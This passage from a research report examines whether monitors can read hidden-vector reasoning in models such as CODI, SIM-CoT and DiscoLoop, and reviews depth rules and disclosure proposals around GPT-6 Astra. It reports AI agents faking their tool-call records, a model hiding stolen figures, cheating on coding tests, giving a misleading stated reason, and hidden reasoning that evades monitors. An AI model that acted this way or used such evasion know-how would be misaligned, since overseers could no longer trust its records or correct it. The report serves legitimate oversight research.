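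The test covered only four mathematics solutions, averaging 420 tokens. Training used at most three passes, so the model had little chance to learn a long hidden calculation. Still, an overseer could use the same procedure to check other models. If a few passes did not reproduce a model's predictions, the model would probably be relying on hidden results from much earlier tokens.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) carries more hidden state from token to token than earlier designs. In addition to the final vector, each part of a layer can use what the same layer and deeper ones computed at the previous token.

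### DiscoLoop and its readable part

A design that passes hidden vectors could also pass something an overseer can read. DiscoLoop passes both between loops, but it doesn't carry hidden state from one token's last loop to the next token's first loop, so the maximum number of loops still limits its depth.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) began with a failure in plain looped models. They trained a small model with two loops on made-up facts of the form "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol", and then asked it for the wife of Alice's son. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the middle entity, Bob, a probability of almost 1. But the model correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about entities whose facts it had practised combining, and 8.3% of those about entities whose facts it had learned only separately. In the second case, an overseer would have seen the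 correct intermediate step almost every time, even though the model usually gave a wrong answer.

The step was probably so easy to read because the facts in the training data had taught the model to predict "Bob" right after "Alice" and "son", which is where the lens found it.

The second loop failed because the hidden vector for Bob was too different from the ordinary token vector for "Bob". Their cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. When the researchers replaced about half of the hidden vector with the vector of its most likely token, accuracy on both kinds of question approached 100% without retraining.

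DiscoLoop makes this correction part of the model. The next loop receives

h + α × normalise(Σ p_v × W_v)

where h is the hidden state, p_v is the probability that the output stage gives to token *v*, W_v is that token's vector, and α sets the strength of the addition. With this change, the model answered both kinds of question almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues also trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematics text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model.

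The paper calls the added part discrete, but it is a weighted mixture of tokens, much like DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors. An overseer could usefully log the mixture's highest-weighted tokens after every loop. However, the mixture isn't an interpretable bottleneck, because the whole hidden state h also passes to the next loop, which could use information in h that barely affects the token probabilities.

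Even on its own, the token mixture might not count as readable. The case for accepting such mixtures is weaker here because DiscoLoop, like DiffusionGemma, was trained with them. Sheffield and colleagues also reject any state that training adjusts according to how useful it is to later layers, and DiscoLoop's training makes this kind of adjustment.

Removing h from the loop would force all information passed between loops through the mixture. An earlier model, PonderLM, works this way. In the same small-scale comparison, it averaged 49.8, which was 0.7 points below DiscoLoop and no lower than plain looping. Researchers would still have to show that the mixtures are readable, for example with an ablation like the one Engels and colleagues ran on DiffusionGemma.

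## CODI and SIM-CoT: detecting reliance on a hint without a readable trace

Ferreira and colleagues studied what an overseer loses when a model reasons in vectors. Monitors had to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer, and the task was the same for models that reason in text, in vectors or not at all.

CODI and SIM-CoT are ordinary transformers that produce six hidden vectors in place of written reasoning. Each vector becomes the input for the next pass, and after the sixth the model writes its answer. Although they are neither diffusion models nor looped models, this report includes them because they allow a direct comparison with written reasoning and because, as in a looped model, the intermediate work never becomes text. The versions that Ferreira and colleagues tested are based on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, so hidden computation can run through seven passes, or 112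 layers, before the model writes a word.

### How the models learn to reason in vectors

Both methods build on Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed at Meta. Coconut first learns from complete written solutions. Training then replaces the written steps with vectors, one at a time. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven of them and sells the rest for $2 each:

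| Training stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 |
| 1 | [vector], 9 × 2 = 18 |
| 2 | [vector], [vector] |

The loss covers only the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to represent the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced these stages with two tasks that one model learns together. In the teacher task, it writes out the solution and the answer. In the student task, it produces six vectors and then the answer. The total loss is

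L = α × L_teacher + β × L_student + γ × L_KD

The first two terms penalise wrong tokens in each task. The third pulls the student's hidden vectors at the colon in "The answer is:" towards the teacher's by penalising the absolute differences between them, averaged across all layers. Removing this term from a version based on GPT-2 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also leave the last written step out of the training solutions. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its vectors at the colon would contain less of the reasoning.

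With Llama-3.2-1B, CODI solved 55.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 61.6% for a version that writes out its steps and 30.9% for one trained to answer immediately. A developer might want CODI mainly for its speed, since it took 0.27 seconds per problem, while written reasoning took 0.73 seconds.

Nothing in CODI's training determines which vector should contain which step. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second language model, the decoder, which is trained to write the *k*-th step from the *k*-th vector alone. In the example above, it would write "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" from the first vector. The decoder's errors are also used to update the main model, which therefore learns to put each step in its vector. Wei and colleagues wanted to prevent a failure they had seen in Coconut, where accuracy fell to 12.5% when they increased the number of vectors to five. The vectors had become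 nearly identical, and the logit lens showed mostly numbers, with hardly any operators such as + or −.

The model doesn't need the decoder to answer, so a developer can discard it after training, but an overseer could keep it to translate the vectors into text.

### Reading arithmetic in the vectors

Clear reasoning steps could not be read from Huginn's loops, but they often can be from the vectors of CODI and SIM-CoT. For problems that CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues looked for the reference solution's intermediate results among the top five logit-lens tokens. They found 97.1% of these results for problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% for problems with three.

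In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) looked for whole solutions in Coconut and CODI. In one question, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model has to find the total time. The top tokens in Coconut's vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, the results of 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40. Their program works backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers each step needs appear in the question or among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors.

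The program found a known solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in at most 8% of cases, so the lists aren't so long that any solution would appear in them. But most of the models encode only the results of steps. When the program had to find the other numbers in the vectors too, instead of taking them from the question, its success rate fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models.

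An overseer usually doesn't have a known solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also built solutions from the decoded numbers and tested each step by editing the question. If a vector seems to contain 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 10 to 12 should change the decoded number to 36. For Coconut based on GPT-2, they could build a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so failing to find a solution is a sign that the answer may be wrong. When Coconut was based on the larger Llama model instead of GPT-2, the rate fell by as much as 49 points.

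These tests show that a decoded number depends on the question as expected, but they don't show that the model uses the number to produce its answer. Activation patching provides some evidence that it does. Ferreira and colleagues cite a December 2025 experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues used this method on CODI, with arithmetic problems that need two intermediate results. CODI stored these results in its third and fifth vectors. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using an average from problems with a different result lowered it. Replacing the fifth vector also sometimes changed the answer to the one implied by the substituted number, though the model often still gave its original answer.

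The arithmetic may be this readable only because the models learned it from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools might fail on a model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining. The evidence for CODI and Coconut itself comes from short arithmetic problems, where an overseer knows to look for numbers.

### Do the models need the vectors?

If a model could answer equally well without its vectors, reading them would reveal little about how it reached the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need the vectors by cutting the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers stopped changing.

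This undermines a well-known claim that Coconut explores several reasoning steps in parallel. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA, one of the two sets, which asks which category something belongs to, given a web of statements such as "every A is a B". They argued that each vector held several possible next steps, so the model could explore them at once. If the answer is the same without the vectors, any search in them is unnecessary, though the model might still search while it reads the question.

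The advantage of latent reasoning models over models that answer immediately seems to come from training. Using a method from Cywiński and colleagues, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three ways: immediately, after reasoning in vectors, or after writing out steps. All three modes share the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the reasoning. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately.

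On mathematics, the models use at least some of their vectors, but the benefit is uncertain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode CODI model based on Llama scored 2.4 points lower on GSM8K with vectors than when it answered immediately, and 19.9 points lower than with written steps. Cywiński and colleagues had found that the vectors raised a similar model's score by about five points.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Coconut-style models between what the vectors encode and what the answers depend on. A linear formula could convert the vectors into close matches for the hidden states of written steps. Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and swapping in the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues call the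 vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning, which seems too strong given how rarely the answers depended on them. But small targeted edits to an early vector changed up to 24.1% of answers, so the models don't ignore the vectors completely.

### A hint that changes the answer

Ferreira and colleagues' hint is a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer and asks what the model thinks. They ran each question with and without this sentence and counted the model as relying on the hint only if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. If the correct answer is 60, the possible outcomes include:

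| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | yes |
| 60 | 60 | no |
| 45 | 45 | no |

The model always chose its most likely next token, so every question has a definite label. The Guan evaluations, by contrast, can only estimate what fraction of the answers a hint caused.

A wrong hint would have made the monitor's task too easy. The latent models rarely reached a randomly chosen wrong answer on their own (less than 1% of the time on GSM8K), so any answer that matched a wrong hint would have revealed reliance on it. With a correct hint, the monitor has to determine whether the model would have answered correctly without it.

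The original models were unsuitable because they relied on the hint at very different rates. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the user suggested the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on a mixture of questions with and without hints, and saved versions at different levels of reliance. By the end of fine-tuning, CODI answered 94.5% of mathematics questions correctly with the hint and 54.4% without it.

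### The monitors and their scores

All the monitors judged the run with the hint and never saw the run without it. Ferreira and colleagues compared five:

- **Prompted model:** Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, reads the written reasoning and answer and judges whether the hint steered the model. It has no special training.
- **Fine-tuned reader:** a language model trained on labelled runs reads the question, the hint and whatever text the model wrote. For CODI and SIM-CoT, that text is only the answer.
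- **Reader with logit-lens text:** the same kind of reader also sees the top ten tokens for each latent vector.
- **Reader with decoder text:** the same kind of reader instead sees the steps that SIM-CoT's decoder writes from the vectors.
- **Activation probe:** a probe, also trained on labelled runs, reads the hidden vectors at the answer.

The training questions came from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues tested the monitors on unfamiliar questions from SVAMP, which also contains mathematics problems, and SIQA, which asks about social situations. The table shows AUROC averaged over the saved versions of each model. The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the published SVAMP and SIQA scores and the published changes, so they may be off by 0.01 due to rounding.

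| Model | Monitor | GSM8K | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Prompted model | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning | Fine-tuned reader | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Reader, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Reader, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
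| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Reader, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Reader, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Reader, decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | Reader, answer only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

On GSM8K, the best monitor for each latent model scores almost as high as the best one for written reasoning. But a reader that sees only the question, the hint and the answer scores 0.81 on CODI and SIM-CoT. It can probably do this by judging how hard the question is, because a model that gets a hard question right with a hint would often have got it wrong without one. Giving the reader the logit-lens tokens as well raises its score to 0.89, and this increase is a better measure of what the latent vectors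 contribute. The probe may also rely partly on difficulty, which the experiment doesn't separate from evidence that the model used the hint.

### Why written reasoning helps in mathematics

In mathematics, written reasoning often reveals that the model relied on the hint, because the model still writes out its own calculation. In one case, it calculated 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80 and then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. A monitor that flagged all of these contradictions and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.88, the same as the prompted model, which had instructions to look for such contradictions.

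On ECQA, the comparable mismatch is an explanation that never mentions the chosen option, such as reasoning about a bedroom followed by the answer "living room". This happened in 26% of reliant cases and 7% of the others. Many explanations can support a multiple-choice answer, so the model can usually write one that fits the hint. To check this, Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by pairing the reliant answers with explanations from random other questions. The fine-tuned reader's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

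Written reasoning does not guarantee easy monitoring. On ECQA, monitors that read written reasoning did worse than a reader that saw only CODI's answers, though the models being monitored were different and their mistakes may not be equally predictable.

### When the decoder writes fluent nonsense

SIM-CoT's decoder raised the reader's score on GSM8K only from 0.81 to 0.83, much less than the logit lens did. It should have been the most useful translator, because training forced the vectors to be readable to it. On a question about how much someone would save on ice cream and milk, the decoder wrote "2 × 2 = 4" and then "4 × 0.5 = 2" five times, but the model answered 6.

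On ECQA, the decoder failed completely. When asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, SIM-CoT correctly chose Fort Knox, but the decoder's translation was about people going on holiday in a house. Nearly every translation followed a similar pattern. One reason may be that SIM-CoT had about 7,600 training examples for ECQA, compared with about 386,000 for mathematics. The decoder is also a full language model, so it can write grammatical sentences even when the vector contains almost nothing. This is riskier for an overseer than a list of meaningless tokens, because a fluent sentence looks like a real translation.

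The latent vectors may have contained little reasoning to translate. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that removing them doesn't lower accuracy on this kind of question, which may explain some of the weak results. The probe at the answer doesn't depend on the vectors containing the reasoning, and it reached 0.91 for CODI on ECQA.

### New questions and missing labels

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the model reasons in text or vectors. Their results mostly support this on familiar questions, but less so on new ones. Moving from ECQA to SIQA lowered the scores for written reasoning by 0.04 or 0.05 and for the model without reasoning by 0.04 or 0.06. Scores fell by 0.14 to 0.17 for CODI and by 0.17 to 0.25 for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's probe scored 0.53 on SIQA, close to guessing and below the 0.63 from flagging every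 answer that matched the hint. This is a serious weakness, since a deployed monitor will constantly be used on unfamiliar questions. With only two latent models, both built on the same small base model, it's hard to tell whether the larger drops come from latent reasoning or from something particular to their training.

The comparison also covers only one behaviour, which fine-tuning induced and the models had no incentive to hide. Reliance that developed without such training might leave a different signal. The models' six vectors replace only two or three short steps, whereas leading models write thousands of tokens, so the result doesn't extend to models that do most of their difficult reasoning in vectors.

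A more practical loss, which the scores don't show, is the ability to monitor without labelled runs. The prompted model needed none to reach 0.88 on written mathematics, but every monitor that worked on the latent models learned from them, roughly 1,500 for mathematics and 1,100 for ECQA. The researchers could label runs easily by removing the hint and running the question again. An operator who knew where the hint was could do the same and wouldn't need a monitor. Labelled examples of a hidden plan or deliberate underperformance would be much harder to get, because no sentence can be deleted to reveal what the model would otherwise have done. Training pressure can also weaken a probe, because a model may learn to represent the behaviour in a form that the probe misses.

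Ferreira and colleagues suggest that future designs reserve some latent vectors and train them directly to reveal behaviour that an overseer cares about. SIM-CoT is a reason for caution, because its training made each vector decodable but the decoded text was still of little use to a monitor. Revealing a specific behaviour would be simpler than describing a whole reasoning step, but the training would still require labels for each behaviour, and the model might not use the reserved vectors in its own reasoning.

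## NLS depth and GPT-6 Astra: judging and disclosing an architecture

Ferreira and colleagues could only test their monitors on finished models. By then a developer has paid for the training and is unlikely to abandon an architecture because its reasoning is hard to read. Sheffield and colleagues therefore wrote rules that a developer can apply to a design before training a model. They published the rules on Redwood's blog in September 2026, a week after a dispute began over the architecture of OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. They published a paper version in November.

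### Three conditions for a readable node

Their measure is a version of opaque serial depth in which fixed conditions decide which points in a computation count as readable. They call such points natural-language-rooted nodes. The longest path that avoids them is the "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth, or NLS depth. A node has to meet three conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that node. Code, images and audio count as well as prose.
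2. The node outputs only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining, apart from a few that people defined individually, such as an end-of-text marker.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.

Coconut's hidden vectors and abstract CoT both fail the second condition. Abstract CoT gives a model extra tokens with no assigned meaning, and the model learns how to use them during training. These tokens are discrete, like words, but nobody knows what they stand for.

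The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn an opaque model's hidden vectors into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into vectors, then insert the pair between the model's passes. Every path would then go through words, but if the vectors came back almost unchanged, the words would only be a code for them and the model would reason as it did before.

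Sheffield and colleagues also rule out any node that training sends gradients through. A gradient specifies how to change each number so that later layers do better, and those changes needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition because its gradients start at the sampled token and don't run back through it from later steps.

Normal training after that point does not change a node's status. The tokens still count as readable even if a developer penalises long reasoning, rewards the CoT directly or trains until the text becomes garbled. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to judge an architecture before training begins.

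### Counting Gemma 3 1B again

For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, *d* entries per vector and *S* tokens of input, they give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 entries per vector and a maximum input of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their detailed count comes to 1,954. Here is how it runs for one of the 22 layers that attend to a window of 512 tokens:

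| Operation | Depth |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 10 |
| Compare queries with keys | 9 |
| Rescale the results and apply the exponential | 2 |
| Sum the weighted values over 512 tokens | 10 |
| Divide by the total weight | 1 |
| Combine the attention heads | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the layer's input | 3 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs would take 11 rounds, but the first row lists 10 because the first gate can combine four numbers at once. Gemma's activations are 16-bit and each gate input is 32-bit, so two activations fit into each input.

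In the four layers that attend to the whole input, the weighted sum covers 32,768 tokens and takes 16 rounds instead of 10, so each of these layers has a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32. The total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Across open-weight models, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers. No open-weight model that reasons in a written CoT has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Besides DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main outlier is Kimi-K3, a Chinese model that uses DeltaNet layers. The researchers find its extra depth somewhat concerning.

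Depth has grown slowly. In open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and put it into parameters and data in the usual proportions, depth should grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and double every three to four years. A full-bandwidth transformer could gain more depth in a single long answer than decades of such growth would add.

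### The verdict on DiffusionGemma and on loops

LLaDA and Dream pass because only tokens and masks go from one denoising step to the next. DiffusionGemma fails because its self-conditioning vectors are blends of tokens, which the second condition excludes. Under the rule, therefore, the larger of the two bounds that Engels and colleagues calculated applies, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's. The exact numbers would differ because the two groups allow different gates. DiffusionGemma would still fail if improbable tokens were filtered out, because the condition excludes even a blend of three tokens.

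Sheffield and colleagues know of the evidence that people can read most of what these vectors contain. They call such work worthwhile but doubt that it can fully replace a CoT, and they predict that it will become less effective as models grow. That prediction is about larger models, so it doesn't contradict the results for DiffusionGemma.

They suspect that drafts like LLaDA's will be hard to follow, so they also considered a stricter rule that would allow only one token, or perhaps one sentence, per pass. They leave this rule out of the main definition because they don't currently expect it to make much difference.

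A looped version of Gemma 3 1B that ran all 26 of its layers four times before each token would have an NLS depth of 4 × 1,922 + 32 = 7,720. When the number of loops can vary, Sheffield and colleagues care most about the highest number used in practice, but they say the highest number that would still improve performance could also be informative, which matters for Astra.

### Where a rule and a test part ways

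If a developer trains a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, its NLS depth stays the same because the architecture and vocabulary are unchanged. A monitor would still have less to read, and a test would probably show this. DiffusionGemma, by contrast, fails the rule, but monitors that read its finished text did about as well as they did with Gemma 4.

The rule lets a developer compare designs quickly and drop the worst before training any of them. Test results also depend on the tasks and on how hard the testers push the model to hide things. DiffusionGemma's good result came from six datasets, none of which involved deception. A reply to the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is reasoning in hidden vectors) argues that people who rely on monitorability tests alone will overestimate safety. It proposes commitments based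 on both architecture and test results, partly because a limit on architecture would give interpretability research more time.

But an overseer needs a monitor that works, and a low depth doesn't provide one. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, has been asking experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), which quotes him, reports that they have so far agreed that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He calls a depth in the hundreds (the post takes him to mean layers) "a fake bound". If he is right, even today's models may not be shallow enough for their depth to guarantee much.

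Sheffield and colleagues considered building a test into the rule, for example by requiring that the CoT stay legible or that the model perform equally well when someone paraphrases its reasoning. They decided against both because no one can tell before training whether a model will pass. A legibility requirement would also tempt developers to train the CoT to look like clean English, which could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

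A developer can use the rule to find the designs that need the most testing, then rely on the test results to decide whether to deploy them.

### What OpenAI said about Astra's depth

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

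The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, recommends "all else equal" using architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods provide similar insight. This written norm is not a red line, because the Forum says that other considerations may take priority. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

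OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood and others quote this sentence, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a technical account of the figure. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

The sentence is reassuring about the worst case, a model that carries hidden vectors from token to token, because such a model would be thousands of times deeper. It is less informative about smaller changes, because Pachocki didn't define depth and GPT-4's depth isn't public. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the usual rate of growth, a threefold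 increase in depth would take more than five years.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats this possibility as a serious concern. It finds no reason to fear a looped model more than an ordinary one of the same depth, but argues that a looped model is more likely to end up very deep because a developer can train it with little compute using few loops and add more later.

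It's unclear whether more loops would help a frontier model. The post cites Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters that uses only two loops, while the much smaller Huginn averaged 32 in training. This comes from a literature summary that the author had an AI model write, and the author hadn't read most of the papers.

There is also no agreed depth at which to worry. During the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI's agents faked the records of their tool calls. The post's author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough for a model to work out a robust way of faking such records without writing out its reasoning, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

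### Why depth alone doesn't explain the fall in monitorability

On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that CoT monitorability had decreased substantially. OpenAI had run Guan and colleagues' test suite, with some additions, on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths, while one that read only actions and outputs did better, partly because Astra was worse at hiding stolen figures in a document. A monitor with access to everything usually did worse on Astra.

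Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter CoTs, some of them empty. On three kinds of task, including one where the model could cheat on impossible coding problems, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer CoTs of the same length. It remained on two others. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra gave an apparently independent reason in its CoT, which a model can do without extra depth.

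Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its CoT. OpenAI instructed the models to do things such as avoid certain words or alternate upper and lower case while they reasoned. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. This control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. Architecture is normally fixed during that stage, so depth can't explain the increase by itself, although a deeper model might learn such control more easily.

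OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the increase in control of the CoT, but that assurance doesn't extend to the whole fall in monitorability. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less on CoT monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

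Depth could still contribute to the last of these. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without a CoT may have grown about tenfold. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*, MBaert (2026) measured a smaller increase, to roughly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's level and seven times GPT-4's, and concluded that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for this ability.

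That conclusion may be too quick. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study of open-weight models in which a 1.3-fold increase in layers was associated with a doubling of task length. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase task length about sixfold, close to the sevenfold difference from GPT-4. But the post warns that the study had several confounders, and extra loops probably add less than extra layers. The public numbers are therefore consistent with depth playing either a large or a small role.

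OpenAI could find out more by running Astra with fewer loops, if its design allows that, and repeating the tests. It could also train two smaller models that differ only in their loops. Outsiders can't do the first experiment, and they don't know enough about Astra's design to do the second well.

### What developers could disclose

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from AISI, examines how oversight may weaken as AI systems change. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. Its premise is that safety increasingly depends on being able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. An architecture with unreadable reasoning could affect all three. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the agents' CoTs was one of the only ways to piece together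 what had happened in the Hugging Face attack.

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies for three things. The first is a regular, independently verified report on the opaque serial depth of their models. It would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier. Internal prototypes would be included because a company can abandon an architecture most easily before it becomes a product. The verifier wouldn't need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough if employees could also report false claims to the verifier.

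Companies would publish how they count depth, which would supply the definition missing from Pachocki's statement, and apply the same method to open-weight models. They would also disclose whether their agents exchange hidden vectors. Depth doesn't measure that risk well, because thousands of agents could share parts of their internal caches while adding little to the longest path.

Redwood's second request is for evidence from stress tests. Outside experts would see the unredacted results about every six months and run their own experiments. In one test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor tries to catch it doing the side task. Testers first tell the model to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. A new architecture that made a model much deeper could trigger an extra review.

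The third is a published policy on which architectures a company considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is safe, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing goes into these architectures.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* focuses on behaviour instead. It asks developers to give third parties access to CoTs and to report four indicators: how natural the CoT is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the CoT helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

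Disclosure doesn't remove the commercial reason to build opaque models. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit from monitorable architectures, but a company that keeps them could lose to one that doesn't. The coordination needed depends on the "monitorability tax", the overall disadvantage to a developer of staying monitorable. Voluntary agreements might be enough if the tax is small, but a large one would probably require regulation or an international agreement.

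Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture, and he wants widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the system card, OpenAI says that it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't specify the limit. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have publicly adopted Redwood's proposal.
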